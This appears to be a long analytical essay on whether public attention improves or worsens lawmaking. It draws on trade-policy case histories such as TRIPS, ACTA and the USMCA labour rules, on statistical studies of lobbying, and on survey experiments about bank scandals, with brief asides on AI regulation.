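There are two standard explanations of how the act lowered tariffs. The simpler one is that presidents answer to the whole country, so they consider costs to consumers that a senator from a sugar state can ignore. Michael Bailey, Judith Goldstein and Barry Weingast instead emphasise exporters. Before 1934, an American car maker had little reason to lobby against a duty on imported shoes. Once the United States could lower its shoe duty in exchange for lower car duties abroad, the car maker had a reason to oppose the shoe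 industry. An agreement also needed only the president's signature, not the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty, and repealing a cut meant breaking a promise to another country. Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast argue that the system sustained itself because the extra trade strengthened exporters and weakened industries that competed with imports.

Hiscox (1999), in *The Magic Bullet?*, disputes both explanations. He argues that Congress didn't learn from Smoot-Hawley, since only 9 of the 225 House members who voted on both laws moved towards freer trade, and that the act passed because Democrats had won the 1932 election. Presidents didn't naturally favor free trade either. Republican presidents had supported high tariffs for decades, and a 1922 law had already let the president adjust duties by up to half. By Irwin's count, presidents used that power 38 times up to 1929, and 33 of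 those changes raised the duty.

Republicans had promised to repeal the 1934 act, so Hiscox asks why it survived once they regained Congress in 1946. He credits the Second World War, which wrecked foreign competitors and gave American manufacturers an export boom. Later, Republicans gained voters in southern and western states that exported a lot. House Republicans voted 140 to 33 against renewing the president's power in 1945, and 113 to 80 in favor in 1955. Democrats moved the other way as imports began to hurt unions in textiles and steel, which is hard to explain if freer trade removes its own opponents.

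Irwin and Kroszner (1997), in *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in the Republican Conversion to Trade Liberalization, 1934-1945*, take a middle position. They found that Republicans' ideology changed little but that Republicans became more sensitive to exporters, which they think the act's design may have caused. Goldstein later qualified the standard account too. In *America and Trade Liberalization* (2014), she and Robert Gulotty argue that presidents chose their tariff cuts to avoid alarming a majority in Congress. That would mean the act helped presidents manage political pressure more than it freed them from it.

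Hiscox seems right that the design couldn't have survived without favorable conditions, but it did give exporters more reason to defend the system. The system also lowered tariffs less than its reputation suggests. Irwin attributes only about 29% of the fall in average tariffs between 1932 and 1954 to negotiated cuts. Most of the rest came from inflation, which shrank fixed duties relative to prices, just as earlier deflation had raised them.

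Delegation can also lead to higher tariffs. In *The Illusion of the Free Trade Constitution*, Nzelibe (2016) doubts that presidents are less open to protectionist pressure than Congress. The 1962 Trade Expansion Act, which renewed the president's power to negotiate lower tariffs, also let presidents restrict imports on national security grounds. In 2018 President Trump used that power to put a 25% tariff on steel without a vote in Congress. An AI law that left its main thresholds to an agency might similarly attract few lobbyists when it passed, and its strictness would then depend on who ran the agency.

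### Fast-track and the advisers

By the 1970s, trade agreements covered regulations as well as tariffs, so Congress often had to change American law to carry them out. Foreign governments were reluctant to bargain if Congress could rewrite the result. In 1974 Congress created a procedure called fast-track, under which it must vote yes or no on an agreement by a deadline. It can't amend the agreement, so a senator could no longer trade a vote on lumber for a vote on sugar. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free trade, credits fast-track with several large agreements, including the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1993.

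Congress has to renew fast-track, and in 1998 House Democrats voted 171 to 29 against giving it to President Clinton, a fellow Democrat. Fast-track also makes the period before Congress votes on a trade agreement more important, because anyone who wants a clause must get it into the text while negotiators are still writing.

The 1974 law also set up committees to advise those negotiators. Members with security clearance can read proposals that the public can't see, and the government can close their meetings to protect its bargaining position. The Washington Post counted 566 committee members in 2014 and found that 480 (85%) came from companies or trade associations. Unions and environmental groups have their own committees, but most of the committees on particular industries consist of people from those industries. In 1999 environmental groups sued for a seat on the two forestry committees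 and won.

Negotiators do need this advice. A car-parts company knows which foreign safety test keeps its brakes out of a market, and an official probably doesn't. But the company has no reason to mention that the foreign test catches faulty brakes, and under this system there may be nobody else in the room who knows.

### The patent agreement

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) shows what such access can achieve. It came into force in 1995 and requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant patents, including on medicines, that last at least twenty years from the date of application. Many developing countries had not granted patents on medicines before, so local companies could make cheap copies.

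In *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), the political scientist Susan Sell traces the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property to a small group of American executives. In 1986 the heads of Pfizer and IBM helped found the Intellectual Property Committee, which had about a dozen corporate members. Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, also chaired the president's main committee of outside trade advisers. The Intellectual Property Committee persuaded business federations in Europe and Japan to support its aims, and in 1988 the three groups gave governments a detailed joint proposal. The committee's consultant told Sell that it got 95% of what it wanted. She concludes that twelve corporations in effect made public law for the world.

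Sell attributes this to more than lobbying. American officials worried about falling behind Japan and welcomed a plan that would help successful exporters. Developing countries accepted TRIPS partly because the United States threatened them with trade sanctions and because the wider deal promised better access for their textiles and farm goods. But consumer and patient groups hardly took part, and few voters anywhere knew that trade negotiators were discussing patents.

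The consequences became public during the AIDS epidemic. Around 2000, a year of brand-name treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version to a medical charity for $350. It could do this because TRIPS gave India until 2005 to start patenting medicines. These long transition periods were the main thing the American companies had failed to prevent. Meanwhile, 39 drug companies were suing South Africa over a law that would let it import cheaper medicines. They dropped the case in April 2001 after worldwide protests. That November, WTO members declared that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health, and confirmed that countries could license local copies of patented drugs.

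Public attention therefore corrected part of the agreement, but it came seven years after governments signed it and left the twenty-year patents in place. The exporters who had helped defeat protectionism were now the small, organised group with the most to gain. A process that protects officials from one lobby can give another more influence.

### An agreement that Parliament could only reject

The next attempt to strengthen intellectual property rules, the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), met much more resistance. It would have set stricter standards for enforcing copyrights and trademarks across borders. In *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU*, Crespy and Parks trace the opposition back to documents leaked in 2008, which showed that officials had shared information about the talks with industry lobbyists but not with public interest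 groups.

Digital rights groups began working with a few members of the European Parliament, some from the Swedish Pirate Party. They warned that ACTA would criminalize file sharing and restrict trade in generic medicines. Street protests spread in early 2012, and Statewatch's *European Parliament rejects ACTA* records a petition with 2.8 million signatures. *European Parliament* (Jasserand, 2012) notes that five parliamentary committees advised against the treaty. In July, Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, although the EU and 22 of its member states had already signed.

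Large business associations and the music and film industries supported ACTA, and their opponents had little money. Dür and Mateo (2014) attribute ACTA's defeat to a spiral in which campaigners drew public attention to the issue, the attention drew in more groups, and politicians gave way. *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, an earlier paper by Dür and Mateo based on 80 interviews, adds that business had to start lobbying in public, which it was badly prepared to do. Farrand (2015) compares ACTA with three European copyright directives that industry had lobbied for successfully, and names political salience as one factor in whether such lobbying works.

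Crespy and Parks give more weight to Parliament's own ambitions. A 2009 treaty had given it the power to block trade agreements, and members wanted to show that they would use it. Protesters against European austerity policies after the financial crisis had no such ally in Parliament, because national governments made most of the decisions, and the protests had much less effect.

Some of the alarm about ACTA was out of date. Negotiators had already dropped a draft clause that suggested cutting off internet users who repeatedly broke copyright, and the final text required criminal penalties only for deliberate copying on a commercial scale. Supporters could fairly complain that the public was rejecting an earlier draft. But negotiators had kept the drafts secret for much of the talks, so the public had learned about them mainly through leaks. By the time millions of people were paying attention,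 Parliament could only accept or reject the text.

An AI bill that first draws wide attention when it reaches California's governor is in a similar position, because the governor must sign or veto the whole bill. Attention has to come earlier to improve a rule rather than just stop it.

### Investment courts

In the talks on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), which the EU and the United States began in 2013, the public got involved while the text was still being negotiated. The main dispute was over investor-state arbitration, which lets a foreign company sue a government before a panel of private arbitrators. The two sides usually pick one arbitrator each and agree on a third. There is no proper appeal, and much of the process can be confidential. The tobacco company Philip Morris was then using such a procedure to challenge Australia's plain cigarette packaging,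 in a case it lost in 2015.

The European Commission paused this part of the talks in 2014 and consulted the public, receiving 149,399 replies. About 97% came through campaign websites that supplied ready-made answers, almost all hostile to arbitration. As with the form letters on the Volcker Rule, the total is weak evidence of how many people had thought about the details. But about 450 organisations also replied, many of them at length.

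In 2015 the Commission proposed replacing the panels with a standing court. Governments would appoint its judges in advance, the court would assign cases to them at random, and a second court would hear appeals. Judges would be barred from representing investors in other cases. The public had objected to private arbitration in general terms, and officials and lawyers had turned the objection into rules. This is close to what Gormley called operating-room politics.

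TTIP stalled in 2016, but the EU put the investment court into its agreement with Canada, whose text both sides had supposedly finished two years earlier. It also used the model in agreements with Singapore and Vietnam, so the public fight over TTIP changed deals that few Europeans had noticed. In *The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership*, Eliasson finds correlations between the campaign groups' activities, public opinion and changes in the Commission's approach. These correlations don't prove that the campaigns caused the changes, since the Commission already planned to tighten the old rules before the consultation.

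Many campaigners said the court was the old system under a new name, Germany's association of judges saw no need for it, and business groups feared that judges chosen by governments would favor governments. The court can't start work under the Canadian agreement until every EU member state ratifies the agreement, and several still hadn't by 2024, seven years after most of it took effect.

### The new North American agreement

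Trump attacked NAFTA throughout his 2016 campaign, and in November 2018 he signed a replacement with Canada and Mexico. Democrats won the House of Representatives that month. Fast-track still prevented Congress from amending the agreement, but House leaders could delay the vote. A small group of House Democrats spent much of 2019 negotiating with Trump's trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, and that December the three governments signed a list of changes.

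Under the 2018 text, a government accused of breaking its labour commitments could have stopped a panel from hearing the case. The revision closed that gap and created a "rapid response" procedure for disputes about individual factories, mostly in Mexico. If a factory denies its workers the right to organise, the United States can remove the tariff benefits on the factory's goods, and independent labour experts can investigate. The first case, in 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao. Workers there then voted out their old union and chose an independent one, which won them a raise of about 8.5%.

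The changes also removed a requirement to protect makers of biologic drugs, which come from living cells, from certain cheaper competitors for at least ten years. American law already protected them for twelve. Democrats objected that the agreement would prevent Congress from shortening that period. Canada would have had to extend its protection from eight years to ten.

The House approved the agreement by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10, whereas NAFTA had passed the House by only 234 to 200. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the new agreement is a counterexample to the Secret Congress theory. Both parties could claim credit, Trump for replacing NAFTA and Democrats for fixing his replacement. The main American union federation, which had fought NAFTA, endorsed the new deal.

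The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement was a prominent political issue, but its final bargaining drew fairly little public attention. House leaders announced the deal on the same day as the articles of impeachment against Trump, which took most of the coverage. Few voters could have described the procedure for blocking a labour panel. They cared about factory jobs, which gave Democrats a reason to hold out for enforcement and Trump a reason to accept it.

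### Comparing the cases

| Rules | Coverage | Outside checking | Consequences of breach | Precision | Durability and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoot-Hawley, 1930 (open to producers) | Almost 3,300 goods | Weak: Congress overrode expert findings | Importers had to pay the duty | Poor: little help for most farmers | Negotiators began cutting rates within five years |
| Trade agreements act, 1934 (quiet) | Countries that signed, with cuts extended to others | Congress had to renew the power | Other countries could withdraw their own cuts | Good: exchanged specific cuts | Renewed until the 1960s |
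| TRIPS, 1994 (quiet) | Nearly all trading countries, with delays for poorer ones | WTO panels | Trade sanctions | Good, for patent owners | Patent terms survived; health exceptions clarified in 2001 |
| ACTA, rejected by the EU in 2012 (noisy) | Signatories only | A committee of member governments | No tribunal or sanctions | Disputed, especially on the internet | Never took effect |
| EU investment court, 2016 (noisy) | Investors under particular agreements | Standing judges and appeals | Governments pay compensation | Better than the old model | Waiting for ratification in 2024 |
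| North American labour rules, 2019 (noisy) | Mostly Mexican factories | Independent labour experts | A factory can lose its tariff benefits | Good: aimed at a particular factory | Governments review the agreement every six years |

TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, does well on nearly every test. It covers most of the world, an outside panel checks compliance, and a country that breaks it can face sanctions. A patient who can't afford a patented drug would still call it a bad rule, and would see its strong enforcement as part of the problem. The tests don't show whether a quiet process chose the right aim.

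The usual verdict on Smoot-Hawley also depends on whose goals are used to judge it. Economists condemn the act because it raised prices and reduced trade. But Willis Hawley, who led the bill through the House, wanted to stop imports that harmed American producers, and the act did that for many manufacturers. It more clearly failed to keep the Republican Party's promise to farmers, because the country exported much of its wheat, cotton and tobacco, and a duty on imports couldn't raise the price of those crops.

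Someone who considers stronger copyright enforcement essential will think public outcry destroyed a useful rule when ACTA was defeated. Karel De Gucht, the EU's trade commissioner, said after the vote that European innovation still needed protection, according to Firstpost. Digital rights groups saw no loss, because they thought the agreement would do harm. Likewise, the investment court looks better to a government that fears lawsuits than to an investor who expects to bring one, and drug companies disliked the 2019 revisions that unions praised.

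The three noisy cases give little reason to fear that public attention ruins drafting. Two produced rules that were more precise than the drafts they replaced, and the third produced no rule. In both successes, though, specialists wrote the new text after the public objected, and they had at least several months to do it.

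## Statistical studies of lobbying and lawmaking

Case histories do not show how often an industry gets its way when the public isn't paying attention, or how often publicity kills a bill. To measure this, researchers have to record the same facts about many issues, including dull ones. Political scientists have done this for lobbying in Brussels and Washington, and for lawmaking in Congress and the American states.

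### Who wins when the press is silent

If Culpepper is right about quiet politics, money and expertise should matter most on issues that voters ignore. Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *Influence, affluence and media salience*, tested this on 41 issues before the European Union. They surveyed lobbyists and received 183 replies, each saying whether the lobbyist's own organisation had significantly affected the EU's decision and naming any other groups that had. The researchers counted a group as influential only if it claimed influence and at least one other group agreed. They then estimated how a group's chance of influence varied with its staff size, controlling for factors such as how much the issue mattered to the group and whether it belonged to a coalition.

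| Staff | Chance of influence on a quiet issue | Chance of influence on a salient issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 25% |
| 50 | 70% | 7% |

Stevens and De Bruycker attribute the reversal to what officials need from lobbyists. On a quiet issue they need technical information, which is expensive to produce. Once the media cover the issue, officials also want to know what voters will accept, and a small campaign group can tell them that cheaply. A proposed tax on financial transactions, for example, drew heavy coverage. By this measure, a savings banks' association with more than 30 staff in Brussels had no influence on the proposal, while a network of debt campaigners with five staff had some.

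The influence scores depend partly on what groups said about themselves. Asking a second group to confirm each claim removes simple boasting, but lobbyists can only credit groups they have heard of. On an obscure issue, those are probably groups with big offices, while on a famous issue they include any small group that got into the newspapers. Lobbyists' impressions could therefore produce much of this pattern even if staff numbers mattered equally on both kinds of issue. A bank that had weakened a popular tax would also have a reason to deny it.

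Some errors probably bias the result in the opposite direction. The survey averaged between four and five replies per issue, so if a company privately persuaded one official, there might have been no respondent who could confirm it. The survey would then understate business influence on quiet issues. Overall, the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

*The people versus the money* (2024) analyzed the same 41 issues and found a smaller advantage for large groups. It scored each group by the share of surveyed lobbyists who named it as influential, and the predicted score rose from 10% for a group with one staff member to 25% for a group with fifty. This estimate averages over quiet and salient issues, so it should be smaller than the gap on quiet issues alone. Extra staff helped only if at least half of Europeans shared the group's position, and popularity did little for groups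 with few staff. On these estimates, the European Banking Federation would have gained almost nothing by hiring more lobbyists to oppose tighter rules on bankers' pay, because only 12% of Europeans shared its position.

All 41 issues had appeared in an EU-wide opinion poll, so even the quiet ones had drawn some attention. Pollsters rarely ask about the technical requirements that officials write after a law passes. If money matters more as attention falls, these studies may underestimate its effect on the most obscure rules.

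Publicity doesn't always cancel the advantage of money, either. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* covers six issues in a field that had drawn hundreds of thousands of protesters. Richer groups were still more likely to get what they wanted, and so were groups with public opinion on their side. Six issues are too few to overturn the earlier result, but the finding makes it doubtful that wealth becomes a handicap once an issue is well known.

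In a later study, *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, Stevens examined which subjects the European Commission takes up in the first place. He interviewed 37 Commission officials and 148 lobbyists and collected 818 news articles on 56 issues. He measured influence by asking groups whether they had it and by checking whether the agenda matched what they wanted. Citizen groups had more influence than business groups, but only when they appeared in the media. Business groups did worse when their lobbying became public.

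A group's wishes could match the agenda by coincidence, since the Commission may have planned to act anyway. Stevens's explanation is still plausible. Officials want to know how much the public cares when they are deciding whether to act on a subject, and they need technical expertise more when they write the details. Citizen groups may therefore have the most influence over whether a subject is considered, then lose influence to companies as drafting begins.

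### Money in Washington

A large American study found that money was a poor predictor of which side won a policy dispute. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) followed 98 randomly selected issues in national politics. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people and gathered records on more than 1,200 organisations, including their budgets, lobbying costs and campaign contributions. The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource.

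One reason is that rich groups often work with poor ones. In 2000 telephone companies led a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills. The companies had the money, and consumer groups made the campaign look less self-interested. The House passed the repeal with only two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. If the repeal had become law, a consumer group with a tiny budget would have shared in the companies' victory, because everyone on a side gets the same result.

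Well-funded lobbying also tends to provoke well-funded opposition. The team found a large funding imbalance on only 19 of the 98 issues. On 12 of them the richer side wanted a change, and it got one five times. On the other seven it defended the existing policy and lost only once. These numbers are small, but they suggest that money is more useful for preventing a new rule than for winning one. A company facing a new safety law is usually trying to prevent it.

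The comparison of richer and poorer sides also leaves out part of what Culpepper was describing, because 17 issues had no active conflict and therefore no opposing sides to compare. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues later wrote that business can get the policies it wants when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents lack the resources to oppose it on every issue. The near-even record in contested fights is compatible with business winning easily when unopposed.

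The existing policy may also reflect earlier lobbying. An industry that got a favourable law twenty years ago only has to keep it in place, and the study would count that as an ordinary win for the status quo. The data are also old, and Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether business has since gained an advantage over citizen groups.

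### Whether well-known issues get stuck

A majority party in Congress can rarely pass its agenda alone. According to Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules Maybe Not*, the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee listed 254 policy priorities of majority parties over 30 years. The majority achieved only 10 of them, or 4%, without help from members and leaders of the minority party. If publicity regularly stopped the parties from compromising, as the Secret Congress argument suggests, it would block most federal laws.

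The 98 Washington issues allow a rough test because the team also measured how much media and government attention each one received. The table shows how many had led to at least a modest policy change after four years.

| Attention | Issues | Policy changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Moderate | 35 | 12 | 34% |
| High | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| Very high | 7 | 4 | 57% |

Policy changed more often on the better-known issues. Differences this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time, so they are weak evidence that attention helps, but they don't show that it blocks change. Reporters may also follow issues on which policy already looks likely to change. Policy changed on four very well-known issues, three of which were major initiatives of the president, including the No Child Left Behind schools law. The parties in Congress were also less divided around 2000 than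 they are now.

### Presidents and party-line votes

Frances Lee's research addresses the part of the Secret Congress argument that concerns presidents. In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), she studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda, even after she controlled for subject. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reports her figures for issues on which liberals and conservatives had no clear opposing positions. Of these, 39% ended in party-line votes, rising to 56% when the president took a position. The share of Senate votes on presidential initiatives also grew, from about 15% in the early 1980s to 25%.

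In *Dividers, Not Uniters*, Lee gives much the same explanation for this as Yglesias and Bazelon, that a president's success mostly helps the president's party. In *Beyond Ideology*, she extends the argument to many other partisan fights, which she thinks are more about power than the proper role of government.

Lee's comparison is better than a simple count because it controls for subject, but presidents still choose which issues to join. If they tend to pick ones where a fight is coming, the gap would overstate their effect. Her baseline is probably also out of date. Roll Call found that majorities of the two parties opposed each other in 85.3% of votes in 2025, more than ten percentage points above the previous record, set in 2023. Those figures cover every kind of floor vote, so they aren't directly comparable to Lee's, but a president has less room to divide parties that already vote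 against each other so often.

A president's support can also make a bill more likely to pass. The administration actively pushed for change on 12 of the 98 issues, and policy changed significantly on seven of them within two years. Policy changed significantly on ten of the other 86. After allowing for the resources on each side and other factors, the team estimated that the existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years if the administration wasn't trying to change it, and a 29% chance if it was. When the administration defended the existing policy, the chance of change fell from 24% to 6%.

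Some of this must be because presidents tend to back proposals that already have a chance. Still, a president's support can lose a bill votes from the opposing party and gain it more from the president's own. An AI bill with no president behind it might be less divisive but also less likely to reach a vote.

### What coverage does inside Congress

Party leaders and committee chairs normally decide which bills get a hearing and what goes into them. John Lovett, who wrote *The Politics of Herding Cats*, says in an interview with Grossmann that heavy media coverage of a bill weakens that control. Reporters want more than the leaders' version, so they interview ordinary members, who promote their own ideas. Leaders then find it harder to unite their party around one text, especially when their majority is small.

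His example is the Republican attempt in 2017 to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Republicans agreed on repeal, but moderate and conservative House members disagreed on a replacement, and the Senate wouldn't accept the version that finally passed the House. But the party would have had the same disagreement if nobody had reported it.

Lovett's research began with Jack Kemp, a New York Republican who became one of the main figures behind a huge tax cut without ever sitting on the House committee that writes tax law. But Lovett thinks few members can repeat Kemp's success, and that members can more easily use the media to stop a bill than to advance one. Leicht makes a similar point about public pressure on AI.

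The same interview includes evidence that coverage often follows conflict. For her book *Combative Politics*, Mary Layton Atkinson started with another scholar's list of important laws. Laws that passed by slim majorities received five times as much coverage as those with overwhelming support from both parties. This supports the Brown Political Review's objection to the Secret Congress theory.

### What happens when legislatures open their doors

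Legislators often say that they can't bargain in public. *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, by Harden and Kirkland, tests this claim in the American states, which adopted open-meeting laws at different times during the twentieth century. Several legislatures later exempted themselves from these laws. Harden and Kirkland could therefore compare the same legislature before and after its meetings became open and, in some states, after it was allowed to close them again.

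Open-meeting laws made almost no difference to how many bills legislatures passed, how often they finished their budgets on time, or how polarised they were. The estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (2019), suggests that legislatures may deliberate somewhat better under these laws.

This is good evidence about transparency but weak evidence about salience. Open-meeting laws let people attend, but almost nobody does, so representatives have little more reason to posture than they did behind closed doors.

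The finding suggests that people who want AI laws negotiated quietly gain little by also keeping the negotiations secret. Legislators can hold public hearings, publish drafts and still reach a deal if few voters are paying attention.

However, Harden and Kirkland's later book, *The Illusion of Accountability*, found that more groups register to lobby in states with open meetings and that they give more to sitting legislators, according to a University of Notre Dame summary. Policy in those states matched public opinion no better than elsewhere. Surveys from 2012 to 2020 found that some groups of residents there were more satisfied with their legislature but less likely to know which party controlled its lower house.

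Harden and Kirkland think openness falsely reassures voters, who then pay less attention, while interest groups gain better access. The Smoot-Hawley hearings were similar, in that anyone could attend and producers filled them. On their account, a process can be fully public, draw little attention and favour the groups it affects most. But more registered lobbyists don't necessarily mean worse laws, and nobody has measured whether these states pass laws that suit industry more often.

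*Legislative Transparency and Credit Risk* (Harden, Kirkland and Shea, 2021) examined state bonds between 1995 and 2010 and found that investors came to see states as safer borrowers when their legislatures exempted themselves from open-meeting laws. It concludes that privacy may help states manage their debts.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that budgets were about as punctual with closed meetings as with open ones. A budget can be on time and still involve too much borrowing, so closed meetings may have improved the contents of budgets without changing when they passed. Bond prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may simply have believed legislators who said that privacy would help them make unpopular cuts. A legislature that voted to close its meetings may also have been changing in other ways at the same time.

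### Whether attention brings policy closer to public opinion

Another way to judge a law is by whether most people wanted it. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies on subjects such as abortion, health care and education. State policy agreed with the majority only about half the time. Agreement was more common on policies that drew more public attention, as we would expect if legislators worry about voters who are paying attention. But people may also pay more attention to subjects on which they have firm views, and legislators find firm views easier to follow.

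Researchers who run a large annual survey of Americans asked about 103 major bills between 2006 and 2022. Congress did what the majority wanted on 55% of them, either by passing a popular bill or by stopping an unpopular one. Almost all of these bills were well known, so public attention doesn't guarantee that Congress will follow majority opinion. Public support made a bill more likely to pass the House but not the Senate, where disagreement between the parties mattered more.

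The researchers suspect that Congress would do better on a list that included obscure issues, because much of its routine business is popular and hardly anyone promotes an obscure idea that most people dislike. They also recognise that narrow interests might win on some obscure but disputed issues. Pollsters rarely ask about these, so nobody knows how many there are.

Agreement with the majority is also a poor measure of whether a technical rule works. Pollsters can find out whether people want AI companies to be audited, but they can't get a meaningful answer on whether the law should start at 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations, because most people have never had a reason to form a view. Two audit laws could be equally popular even if one exempted every company that needed an audit.

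### Clauses in the wrong bill

The derivatives act of 2000 and Citigroup's repeal of the swaps rule both passed inside spending bills. *Frankenstein's bills*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kellogg, 2026), tries to measure how common such unrelated clauses are in laws from France, the United States and the European Union. It compares the words in each section of a law with the words in the law's title. A section on racetracks in a law about school meals would get a high divergence score, because it would share almost no words with the title.

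Sections on subjects where lobbyists spent more diverged further from the bill's title, but the link weakened as public attention rose. When attention was low, a one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying spending (a typical step up) was associated with 0.020 more divergence. The figure was 0.012 at average attention and 0.005 at high attention, the last too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the idea that lobbyists get more unrelated clauses into law when voters aren't paying attention.

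The effect is small. Sections typically differ from one another by about 0.15, and lobbying, attention and the other factors in the model together explain less than 1% of the variation within countries. When Kellogg compared whole laws instead of sections, lobbying was still associated with more divergence, but public attention no longer weakened the link. Divergence also rose slightly in election years, when voters should be paying more attention. Kellogg suggests that legislatures may rush through large packages before elections.

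The lobbying figures are also limited because they cover whole industries instead of individual bills and come mostly from the United States. The score doesn't distinguish a favour to a lobbyist from an ordinary compromise. Kellogg found that the most consistent predictor of stray clauses was divided government, in which different parties control the legislature and the executive. Parties that need each other's votes may add unrelated items until enough members are satisfied. Yglesias and Bazelon accept this as a drawback of bipartisan lawmaking.

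### Why nobody has measured the drafting

Researchers have tested, with varying success, whether money matters more on quiet issues, whether presidents divide the parties, whether open meetings prevent compromise and whether attention moves policy towards public opinion. They have rarely tested Leicht's claim that attention makes rules less precise. Kellogg's thesis comes closest because it examines the text of laws, but a clause in the wrong bill can still do exactly what its drafters intended.

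Databases record whether bills pass, so a researcher can collect thousands of examples. But judging how well a bill is drafted takes a specialist, and even a specialist may not know whether a vague phrase was a mistake or the only wording legislators could agree on.

Counting corrections would be easier. A researcher could record how often a legislature had to fix a law within five years, or how often a judge found it unclear, as happened with the limits on commodity speculation in Dodd-Frank. But a famous law attracts more lawsuits and more people looking for mistakes, so the count would make it appear worse drafted than a quiet law even if both were drafted equally well.

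A better study might take pairs of laws on the same subject, one of which had drawn much more attention, and ask specialists to look for loopholes without telling them which was which. Specialists would recognise the best-known laws, so the study would work best on state laws that few people outside the state had read. It would still have to separate the effect of the attention from the effect of the scandal or accident that caused it.

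## Experiments and surveys on what attention does to voters

People who want to keep a rule quiet usually assume that publicity will divide voters by party and lead them to demand crude rules. Researchers can test this by showing some people a news story about the issue and others an unrelated one, then asking everyone what the law should do. Because the researchers assign the stories at random, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the story.

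### Bank scandals in six countries

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States in 2020. About 17,500 of them returned for a second survey, in which they read a news article. The control group read about an ordinary company, such as Office Depot. Other groups read about a real scandal at a large bank (Wells Fargo in the American version). One article gave only the facts, two added comments from either a left-wing or a right-wing party, a fourth blamed the close ties between banks and government, and a fifth followed one victim.

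Participants then rated six statements, such as that bankers whose risk-taking endangers the economy should go to jail. The researchers turned the ratings into a score from 1 to 5. All five scandal articles raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, roughly the same as if one reader in ten had moved one point towards stricter rules and the rest had not changed their views.

Quoting a party made little difference. Support rose by 0.10 with the facts alone, by 0.10 with the left-wing party's comments and by 0.13 with the right-wing party's. Left-leaning and right-leaning people both moved towards regulation. But outside Switzerland, the two party versions ended with almost the same proposal, so the experiment tests the effect of a party taking up a scandal but not of parties fighting over the remedy.

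The results varied by country, and in Britain and Switzerland the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In a third survey a few months later, the researchers used a different scandal in each country and found an average effect of only 0.06, with no clear change in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. They attribute the American result partly to the presidential campaign then under way. If they are right, this slightly supports the case for quiet, because voters may be less open to new information about a company during a bitter election.

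### What angry readers want

*Banklash* offers more evidence that the articles taught readers something new than that they reminded readers of old grievances. An earlier experiment, Culpepper and Lee's *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, looked at anger directly. It surveyed 1,200 Australians in December 2018, after a public inquiry that year had uncovered widespread misconduct by banks, including charging customers for services they never received. One group read about the victims, in an article that ended with a call to break up the banks. Another read about a weak regulator, with a call for jail sentences. A third read a shortened mixture of both articles, which blamed the two main parties for letting banks capture the system.

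All three articles made people angrier and more disgusted, by about one point on a five-point scale for the victim article and the mixture. These emotional reactions were almost identical among Labor supporters, supporters of the governing coalition and people with no party. None of the articles changed the average view on bank regulation. Only the mixture changed any group's views, and only among people with no party, who were a quarter of the sample, or about 60 people in each group. The researchers had expected the mixture to have the weakest effect.

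So publicity can make voters angry without dividing them, but angry voters don't necessarily want a different law. The non-partisans who changed their minds became more supportive of both breaking up the banks and taking them to court, although the mixed article recommended neither. That looks a little like the crude demand that worries advocates of political quiet, since these readers supported whichever punishment the survey offered.

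### Billionaire Backlash

Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*, which they discussed with Grossmann, draws on nearly 70,000 survey responses. They argue that many voters already distrust big companies but rarely have an occasion to act together. A scandal gives them one because everyone learns the same facts at once, and those facts make a complicated issue simple. Someone still has to turn the outrage into a law, as Senator Levin did with the Goldman Sachs hearings.

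One example is Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer who collected signatures for a public vote on data privacy. In 2018 news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. Legislators expected Mactaggart's measure to win, so they passed their own privacy law, partly because they could amend it later. Companies immediately began trying to weaken it. Mactaggart responded with a measure of more than 50 pages that legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and voters approved it in 2020 with about 56% of the vote.

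This rule passed with a lot of public attention and was still detailed, because Mactaggart had worked on the text before most voters took an interest. It is also hard to weaken, but that also means legislators would struggle to remove a requirement that turned out to be strict but useless.

Culpepper and Lee don't expect scandals to change public opinion on every issue. They distinguish hard issues, on which most people have no settled view, from easy ones, on which people know at once what their side thinks. Climate change became an easy issue in the United States. In 2015 reporters revealed that Exxon's scientists had accurately forecast global warming decades earlier, while the company's lobbyists stressed uncertainty. When the researchers later showed people this story, British, French and German readers wanted more climate regulation. So did American Democrats, but Republicans' views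 didn't change.

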